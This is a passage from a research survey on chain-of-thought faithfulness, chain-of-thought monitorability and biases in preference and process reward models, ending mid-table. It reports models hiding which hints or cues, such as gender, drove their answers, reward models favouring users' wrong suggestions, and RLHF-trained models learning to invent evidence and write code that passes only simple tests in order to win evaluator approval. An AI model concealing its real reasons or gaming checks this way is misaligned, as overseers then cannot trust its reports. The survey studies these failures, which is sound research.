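Whether an omission misleads readers depends on what the explanation offers instead. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from Matton and others in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never gave gender as a reason. They cited the candidates' skills in more than 80% of cases and their ages in more than 60%, and one presented the older candidate's age as an advantage. Neither skills nor ages had changed between the two versions, so they can't explain the reversal. A reader who believed these explanations would be wrong about why the model chose as it did, as well as unaware of gender's influence.

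Luo and colleagues measured this kind of mistake. They asked one model to predict how another would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing the other model's explanation of its first answer. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Gemma's explanations made the predictions worse. Qwen's explanations also appeared to make them worse, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the explanations had only been incomplete, they should have helped a little or made no difference.

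They also show how a system can get a perfect disclosure score without the model getting better at reporting what influenced it. They remove from the question everything the model didn't cite as an influence in its explanation, then ask it again. An undisclosed hint can no longer affect the answer, so the score is always 1. This is a useful safeguard against hidden influences.

### Inconsistency without a planted cue

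Models also give unfaithful explanations when answering ordinary questions, without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by asking a question in both directions in separate conversations, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answer yes to both and support each answer with a plausible argument. At most one answer can be right, and a leaning towards "yes" would explain the pair better than either argument does. However, this test can't identify the cause as precisely as an experiment that adds or removes a hint.

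Arcuschin and colleagues also studied solutions to mathematics problems in which the model takes a plainly illogical step and presents the result as if it followed. To test whether models are aware of these errors, they had each model grade its own solutions in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such an error, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors, but this result is weak evidence for that, because a grader that flags most solutions will catch nearly every real error.

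### Cues that take work to use

Most of the hints in these studies name an option outright, so a model can follow one without working anything out. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined harder hints. When a hint was too complicated for the model to use without reasoning in its chain of thought, the chain nearly always showed the model using it.

Dhoot's experiments, which replicate a study of Gemini models by Emmons and others, include a hint that numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hinted option is C. With hints like this, the rate at which models followed a hint without disclosing it fell almost to the level expected with no hint, exceeding it by at most 5 percentage points, for Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the models could work out such hints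 when they had room to write, so they evidently could have followed them but mostly didn't.

Dhoot also measured how much each model needed its chain of thought to decode a hint, by comparing its accuracy with and without the chain. The need varied by model and task. Most models had to write out multiplications of several digits, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do them without writing anything. Concealment never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and task, even where the model could decode the hint without a chain. It should have been high in those cases if models disclosed only what they had to write. Models often write out working they don't need, which is encouraging, but future training may not preserve this habit.

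These results help to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, whereas experiments with planted errors showed that answers depend more on the chain of thought when the task is hard. Hint tests vary the difficulty of the question but not of the hint, so the metadata tag is as easy to read on a graduate physics question as on a school history question. The model is also less sure of its own answer on the harder question, so the same hint is more likely to determine its answer, as Guo and colleagues' measurements imply. The hint then replaces work that the model would otherwise need to write down.

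Planted-error experiments vary the difficulty of that work, and they measure whether the answer follows the text, not whether the text names every cause. An answer can follow the text even when the text omits a cause. For example, a model given a physics question that is too hard for it might pick an option based on a hint in the metadata, write a page of physics leading to that option without mentioning the hint, and still depend on that page for its final answer.

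Someone supervising a model may care less about whether the chain of thought lists every cause than about whether it gives enough information to detect a particular behaviour. Researchers call the second property monitorability. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) measures it by having a second model read the chain and judge whether the behaviour occurred. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that this monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. A chain can score well even if the model never explicitly admits the behaviour, as long as the monitor can infer what happened.

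### Self-report and the ability to reason

A reader can't conclude that a cue had no effect just because the chain of thought doesn't mention it. This is true of every model in these studies, whichever grader is used, although how often it matters ranges from rarely to most of the time. When the model also gives other reasons that would not have produced the answer by themselves, its account of how it reached the answer is wrong. The claim that chains of thought are faithful is therefore not true of current models in general. It holds best where the model has to work in writing to use the cue.

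Hint tests are much weaker evidence that models don't reason than that they fail to report what influenced their answers. The tests count only cases in which a cue changed the answer, and most of the cues make reasoning unnecessary. A student who copies a neighbour's answer and invents some working has been dishonest about that question, but the copying is little evidence of what the student can do in an exam taken alone.

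A model can also reason correctly but describe its reasoning wrongly. Lindsey and colleagues, whose circuit tracing found the unwritten step from Dallas to Texas, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, as schools teach. People make the same kind of mistake. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who tended to choose the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and almost all denied that position had influenced them.

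Models sometimes do cite a hint in their reasoning. Guo and colleagues told small models that the user's dog thought a certain option was correct, and one model wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition". That chain of thought would count as full disclosure in a hint test.

How readily the model follows the hint is the part of a hint test that bears on reasoning, and the disclosure score doesn't measure it. Deferring to a Stanford professor can be sensible, because an expert's opinion is evidence. Guo and colleagues also told Qwen and Gemma that a predictor was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, which is no better than chance and makes its choice worthless as evidence. Both models still moved substantially towards that choice, even when the stated accuracy was zero, which should have moved them away from it. A model that does this is weighing evidence badly, whether or not it mentions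 the predictor.

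## What preference models reward

Developers rely on preference models, which predict the response that people would choose, for tasks that no automatic test can score, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train another model to write responses that get high scores from a preference model. Good reasoning should raise a response's score, but length, confidence or agreement with the user can raise it too. A high score is therefore evidence of good reasoning only if the reasoning raised the score.

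### From pairs to scores

A training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The preference model gives each response a number, $r(x, y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the two numbers into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

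Suppose a sound solution to Maya's shop problem scores 2.0 and the circular one scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1 + e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that people would choose the sound solution 82% of the time. Training reduces $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. This penalty is 0.20 if the annotator chose the sound solution and 1.70 if a hurried annotator chose the circular one, so an unexpected label changes the model much more than an expected one.

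Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 82%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data can determine the scores only up to an added constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. So a solution that scores 2.0 on one problem is not necessarily better reasoned than one that scores 1.0 on another.

The labels are also rough. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare responses from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, people's ratings of identical content ranged from one end of the scale to the other.

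### Benchmarks for preference models

Researchers test preference models on comparisons where they already know which response is better. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of responses. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that these come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and differ in factual or logical correctness. Most RewardBench 2 comparisons have four responses, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three correct and three incorrect responses in styles from plain to elaborate, which makes nine pairs per prompt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that RM-Bench's builders made the incorrect chat responses by inserting factual errors into correct ones, and used unit tests and known answers for code and mathematics.

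The table gives recent scores as percentages. Skywork is a conventional preference model with 8 billion parameters, and its scores come from *Skill-RM* (2026). The other scores come from Subramanian's *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) and are based on samples of the benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little. DReX-Max is a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing text. Its scores on the full RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench were within 2.3 points of those in the table. The remaining rows are for general-purpose language models that Subramanian asked for a verdict.

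| Judge | Reasons in writing first | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| DReX-Max | No | 87.0 | 86.4 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning off | No | 82.7 | 88.4 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning on | Yes | 87.8 | – | 93.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking on | Yes | 88.5 | – | 94.7 |

Accuracy on pairs can't show which feature of a response determined the model's choice. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 80 out of 100 pairs. A model that always picks the longer response will get 80% right, and so will a model that checks every response for correctness but makes a mistake on one pair in five.

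RM-Bench can separate these two models because it varies style independently of correctness. Subramanian found that when the incorrect response was more elaborate, accuracy fell by 11 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 13 points for a decision model called Jev, and 15 to 33 points for the other decision models. These drops are not visible in the average over all pairs. However, controlling for style does not control for other features, such as a confident tone.

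Wu tested how sensitive accuracy is to bad training data by swapping the preferred and rejected labels on a random share of HH-RLHF. For a model with 86 million parameters, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, but swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Swapping half of the labels removed all information about preference from the data, and accuracy fell to chance. However, the correlation between score and response length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

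### Features that drive the choice

To find out what preference models learn from a dataset, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, leaving each pair out of five of the subsets. They did the same with a second dataset, COMMUNITY. Their measure of memorisation is how much better the model predicts a person's choice when that pair was in its training data:

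$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair left out}\big]$$

If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.60 without training on it, memorisation is the difference, 0.35. The researchers then labelled each response for 84 features, including length, politeness and refusal, and used a regression to see which differences between the two responses predicted memorisation.

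The models memorised easy pairs the most, meaning those in which the person strongly preferred one response. The Bradley–Terry formula encourages this because its penalty never quite reaches zero. Even when the ranking is already right, widening the gap between two scores from 1.5 to 3 cuts the penalty from 0.20 to 0.05. For PRISM, the researchers also included the strength of each preference in the training objective, which may have added to the effect.

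The models also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were made. In PRISM, memorisation depended heavily on which chatbot had written each response. The models had learned the styles of the more popular chatbots and had to memorise the cases where a person preferred a less popular one. In COMMUNITY, memorisation depended on the user's level of education, apparently because most of the less educated users had joined in a separate recruitment wave.

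The models relied too much on length and compliance when judging pairs they had not seen. They predicted the person's choice well when the person had preferred the longer response or the one that did what the user asked, and badly when the person had preferred a short response or a refusal. They could get those exceptions right only by memorising them. In some of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred response was a single word.

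Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations, not causes. A longer answer is often better because it contains more of the working, so a model that favours long answers may be responding to the working. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of length by holding correctness fixed. For each GSM8K problem, it compared an incorrect solution (184 words on average) with a correct one of similar length (171 words), and then with the same correct solution padded to about 477 words. A model that rewards only correctness should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

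None of the five reward models tested judged solutions by correctness regardless of length. An older one, based on DeBERTa, was no better than chance at picking the correct solution when the lengths were similar, and usually chose the padded solution when they weren't. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often once it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

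Hedging also lowered an answer's score. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge, although the hedged one was more honest.

The results on agreement with the user bear most directly on reasoning. Fein and colleagues kept only questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, with a rate of 58% for a recent model from the research institute AllenAI. So a reward model that ranks the right answer first can still prefer a wrong one after a user suggests it, much as the models in hint tests switch to the answer a professor chose.

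### Removing one bias at a time

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases by finding the direction in a model's activations that corresponded to length, hedging or answer position and subtracting it. The method failed for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

A correction that works as intended may still cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with RLHF, using Skywork as the reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens the model wrote. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions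 in MMLU didn't change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this by arguing that expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that the reward model already gives higher scores to a confident tone. But accuracy fell by much more than confidence rose. Shorter answers also leave less room to work through a problem, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

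They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far, even when the true quality of every response is known. The proof constructs four cases that look identical on the fixed set and differ only in the model that training starts from. The outcomes differ because they depend on the responses that the newly trained model writes, which needn't resemble those in the fixed set. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are both fixed sets. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

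### Reward models that give reasons

A conventional preference model returns only a number, so researchers need experiments like these to find out what affects that number. A generative reward model generates a written rationale before its verdict, which researchers can compare with the reasons people give.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explain their preferences. They sampled 250 comparisons each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate items and drop vague praise and repetition, then kept the comparisons with three to seven items. The model under test had to list its own reasons, typically five, in order of importance before choosing a response.

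Another language model scored how well each of the model's reasons matched each human item, from 0 for no match to 1 for a full match with the same evidence. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for human item $i$ and model reason $j$. The researchers looked for the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total, using each item and each reason at most once, and defined rationale consistency as the average share of the human items that the model recovered over $N$ comparisons:

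$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

Here $R_h^{(k)}$ is the list of reasons the human annotator gave for comparison $k$. If the annotator gave four reasons and the model fully matched one and half-matched another, the model would score 1.5/4 = 0.375. The one-to-one rule stops a model from matching several human reasons with a single broad one, such as "B follows the instructions better".

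In one comparison, the user asked for advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with the words "count limit 100". The annotator preferred response B and made four points: A left out the name Tips, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, while B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 counted the characters and identified the missing name and B's omission, matching three of the annotator's four points, and scored 0.75. o3-mini cited B's emoji, clear labels and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, and scored 0.

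Over the whole benchmark, o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in a similar way. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Nothing in these results suggests pretence, and o3-mini may simply have checked less.

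They then trained two Qwen models as judges, rewarding each judgment with the product of two scores. The first score was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second was average precision, which gives more credit when the reasons that match human ones are near the top of the judge's list. With four human reasons, matches in first and second place give a score of (1/1 + 2/2)/4 = 0.5, while matches in first and third place give (1/1 + 2/3)/4 ≈ 0.42. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards for verdicts alone.

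| Judge and reward | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Rewarding only the model's verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21, whereas rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.37. Under the verdict-only reward, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the model chose a response first and then praised it. With both rewards, this share was close to zero.

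### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), another group at Alibaba, measured how often models reach a correct verdict but give a flawed critique. They compared preference judgments on HelpSteer3 with solutions to mathematics problems from MATH-500. On HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small reward model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

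In one example, a judge compares two accounts of the French Revolution. It declares both factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. According to the human critique, the second account contains historical errors that the judge missed.

The difference between the two tasks comes largely from the number of possible answers. A guess at a mathematics problem is rarely right, because the answer may be any integer or fraction, while a guess between two responses is right half the time. A judge that finds the deciding flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest will get 80% right, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be guesses. That is close to the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *R-Align* (2026) calls this share of right verdicts "spurious correctness" and reports it separately from accuracy. *Judging the Justification* (2026) tries to reduce it by training a judge on pairs of its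 own judgments in which both reach the correct verdict but one supports it better.

The grading also differed between the tasks. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution. In the preference task, a critique counted as flawed if it didn't resemble the human annotator's, so a judge could lose credit for a sound point that the annotator had not made. This method agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 45 of 49 critiques. Some of the 26% may therefore be grading error, though probably not most of it.

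### Whether human reasons are the right standard

Rationale consistency has the same weakness, because it measures agreement with one annotator's list. In the advertising example, the user wrote "count limit 100" without saying whether this meant words or characters. Response A's four ads total about 65 words, so A met the limit if it was in words. A judge that read the request this way would lose credit even though its reading was reasonable. Wang and colleagues describe the limit as a word count in one place and a character count in another.

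The scale is also hard to interpret. Since each reason can match only one item, a model that gives five reasons can recover at most five of an annotator's seven items, a score of 0.71. It would be fairer to compare the best score, 0.4, with the share of one annotator's reasons that a second annotator would also give, which could be well below 1. In a second test set, on creative writing, Wang and colleagues discarded 143 of 350 comparisons because the three annotators for each one disagreed.

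The reasons people give for preferring a response may not be why they chose it. Wu asked people to choose between two responses and then explain their choice on the next page. On a fifth of the trials, that page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the time, and many defended the rejected response. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

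Human explanations still have some value. HelpSteer3's annotators are experts who had to give reasons for their preferences, and some reasons are easy to check, such as whether an ad contains the word "Tips". But a model could match every reason on an annotator's list even if the list is incomplete, wrong or doesn't explain the annotator's choice.

The improvement on JudgeBench is better evidence that the annotators' reasons contain something useful. JudgeBench scores only verdicts, on questions with objectively correct answers, so the models could not have gained nine and six points just by imitating the annotators' style of explanation. Rewarding the reasons must have taught them to check responses more carefully. The tendency to give human-like reasons transferred less well, with rationale consistency on the creative-writing set rising only from 0.239 before training to 0.253.

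The measure also does not show that the listed reasons produced the verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons. A judge's reasons are a chain of thought, so they need the same tests of causal dependence and faithfulness as any other.

### Judges that think first

Judge models are more accurate when they write a chain of thought before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models on the original RewardBench with thinking on and off. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised accuracy from 77% to 96% on reasoning tasks and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat comparisons. Thinking also made its verdicts depend less on irrelevant details. When the researchers swapped the order of two responses to a reasoning task,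 the model kept its verdict 76% of the time without thinking and 96% with it. Padding the wrong response with extra words still misled the model in both modes, but less often with thinking on.

Even with thinking, the smallest model scored below 50% on the difficult chat comparisons, worse than guessing. On safety questions, giving the largest model a written rubric worked better than letting it think (95% against 88%), probably because those questions test whether a response follows a policy. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that the gain from thinking shrinks as models get larger. Even so, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6's JudgeBench score from 84.4% to 93.1%.

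Another experiment by Subramanian helps explain the gain. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer to each JudgeBench question, and 14 decision models, which write nothing, only had to decide whether each response's final answer matched it. Eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about as well as the judges that think. On JudgeBench, thinking therefore seems to help mainly because the judge solves the problem itself. It can then compare final answers and ignore the steps, so Maya's circular solution would pass. The reference answers lowered the scores of the strongest decision models on RewardBench 2, where the best response often isn't just the one with the right final answer.

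### What a high score shows about the scored model

A preference model scores a response using only the prompt and the response text, so a solution that one model works out gets the same score as identical text that another recalls from memory. The score can't show whether the written steps produced the answer, or whether the model would have answered differently without a hint. At best, it is evidence of the text's quality, and only where the people or models whose judgments trained the preference model could check that quality.

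Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a model's work is hard to check. In one task, a model read a story, answered a two-option question and argued for its answer; in the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with rewards meant to resemble human approval. Reward models trained on human judgments provided the rewards for the story task. The programming task rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

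Training raised the share of outputs that the evaluators accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after it with one reward model, and 47% and 70% with the other. The trained models learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the story, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

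Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of ordinary RLHF, which later work disputes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and reran one of the three experiments. They found that the training program had cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When they reran the original setup, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it regardless.

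When they used a newer Llama model and gave both it and the reward model the whole story, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the truncation was milder.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. Some real supervision does work this way, but the choice narrows the conclusion. The experiment shows that arguments trained to score well with a reward model that couldn't check them also persuaded people who could have looked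 up the story but had only three minutes. It doesn't show that RLHF misleads people when the scorer can check the answer.

Replacing the human scorer with a reasoning model doesn't remove the risk of deception. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, after enough training against a reasoning judge, learned to write responses that deceived much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

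## Whether models can tell valid steps from invalid ones

A model acting as a judge can do well on some preference benchmarks just by comparing final answers, so high scores on them are weak evidence that it can tell valid inferences from invalid ones. Better tests use solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or proofs with no final answer to compare.

### Scoring steps instead of answers

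Outcome reward models score whole solutions, and process reward models score each step. Researchers also call both kinds verifiers. Most work on process reward models builds on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which Lightman and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for the steps in solutions to MATH problems.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers produce labels by sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the correct answer. If six of eight continuations do, the step gets a label of 0.75. As Liu and colleagues explain, this measures the step's value, or the chance of success from that point on, whereas the PRM800K labels record whether the step is correct. The two can differ because a model may fail after a correct step or reach the right answer after a bad one. The first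 line of the circular solution, "Maya bought 4 notebooks", would get a label near 1, because almost every continuation would end on 4.

These scores can be used for best-of-$N$ selection, in which a language model writes $N$ solutions to a problem and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. A process reward model first has to combine its step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while some later models take the lowest, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses both rules for different models. The two rules can select different solutions. For example, if one solution has ten steps scored 0.95 each and another has three steps scored 0.85 each, the products are about 0.60 and 0.61, so multiplying selects the shorter solution, while taking the lowest score selects the longer one.

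Researchers usually judge best-of-$N$ selection by the share of final answers that are correct. A reward model that picks a badly argued solution with the right answer gets full credit, so success at selection doesn't show that it can find flaws. It can miss even obvious ones. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026), a process reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring $x$ to be both at least 5 and at most −5. They attribute such errors to features unrelated to correctness, such as step length and stock phrases. Correcting the scores for these features improved accuracy, while the same correction for random features had little effect.

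### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, released in December 2024, tests error-finding directly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes its contents: model-written solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, each with a note of the first wrong step or of there being none. The judge has to name that step or declare the solution correct. If $a_e$ is its accuracy on solutions with an error and $a_c$ its accuracy on correct ones, its score is

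$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

A judge that passes every solution finds no errors, so its $a_e$ is 0 and its $F_1$ is 0. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, recognised 91.7% of the correct GSM8K solutions but found the first error in only 32.4% of the incorrect ones. Its $F_1$ is 47.9, well below the plain average of the two rates, which is 62.

The table gives $F_1$ scores as percentages from a comparison in *GPRM* by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), who also built the best trained reward model in the comparison.

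| Judge | Source of step labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Sampled continuations | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | People | 48.4 | 33.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPRM-14B | A stronger model, then PRM800K | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | None (prompted to judge) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

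Sampled labels seem to work badly for this task. A reward model trained on them in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) averaged only 27.7, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench. The underlying model matters too, since the averages for Llemma and Qwen differ by 18 points even though both were trained on PRM800K.

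o1-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model, beat every trained reward model in the comparison. That fits a pattern in Liu and colleagues' survey, in which models that reason better also tend to judge better when prompted to act as reward models. The general-purpose models in the comparison all date from 2024, so these scores are probably a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 can do.

Some disagreements about the first error arise because reasoning models often try an approach and backtrack when it fails. A judge that reads only up to the false start will mark it as an error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues gave their judge the later steps as well. This cut the share of cases in which it misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising false starts that the solution later corrected.

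### Scoring a solution without its question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues at Salesforce, February 2025) reported that some reward models give a solution nearly the same score when the question is removed. The researchers tested four open reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much the score changed when they deleted the question, swapped it for a different one, changed its numbers, or cut some or all of the solution's steps. Deleting the question generally changed the score least.

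Deletion also made little difference to best-of-16 selection. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and the smallest reward model chose among them.

| Selection | MATH-500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 95.7 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 64.4 |
| Best of 16, with the question | 85.4 | 96.9 | 45.0 | 38.6 | 66.5 |
| Best of 16, without the question | 86.0 | 96.1 | 45.3 | 37.1 | 66.1 |

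Selection by the reward model gained 2.1 points when the model saw the question and 1.7 when it didn't, or about four-fifths as much. But because the total gain was only 2.1 points, seeing the question could not have added much. On MATH-500, the reward model did 0.6 points better without the question, a difference of three problems out of 500.

The effect is easier to see with a weaker solver, which gains more from selection. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 24.8% without selection. Best-of-8 selection raised this to 35.2% with an outcome reward model and 33.0% with a process reward model. Removing the question from the reward models' input lowered these averages to 32.2% and 31.1%, erasing roughly a quarter of the gain. That is more than the "minimal impact" Xu and colleagues describe in their abstract.

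The researchers conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the question. Their other results count against the stronger claim that reward models ignore the question entirely. When they paired the Llama solutions with the wrong questions, selection did worse than no selection, with averages of 24.0% and 23.2%. A reward model that ignored the question would have been unaffected. Changing the numbers in the question also changed the scores a great deal, as it should, because a solution that uses a price of 3 dollars for pens is wrong if the price in the question is 7.

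A simpler explanation for the deletion result is that solutions tend to restate their questions. A solution to Maya's problem might begin by noting that pens cost 3 dollars, notebooks cost 5, and ten items cost 38. A teacher could then check the rest without seeing the question. Xu and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would remove both the question and the restated facts, then check whether the scores became useless. Restating can't help when a solution restates the facts incorrectly, and such errors may account for part of the quarter that the Llama reward models lost.

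### Right answers with broken reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They built 1,001 pairs, each containing a mathematics problem and a solution with the right answer but reasoning they had broken in one of four ways.

- In 258 pairs, they removed a fact from the problem, so that it had no solution. The written solution still used the missing fact, as if inventing it.
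- In 259 pairs, they shuffled the steps.
- In 228 pairs, they deleted an essential step.
- In the other 256 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a circular or empty argument for the correct answer.

The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and the GSM8K and MATH portions of ProcessBench. In two control sets of 861 solutions each, sound reasoning was paired with right answers and faulty reasoning with wrong ones. The judges graded every solution from 0 to 3 after reading a rubric and six worked examples. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one.

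Nine reasoning models took the test, from o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. So did 195 American adults, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions.

| Task | Nine models (%) | People (%) |
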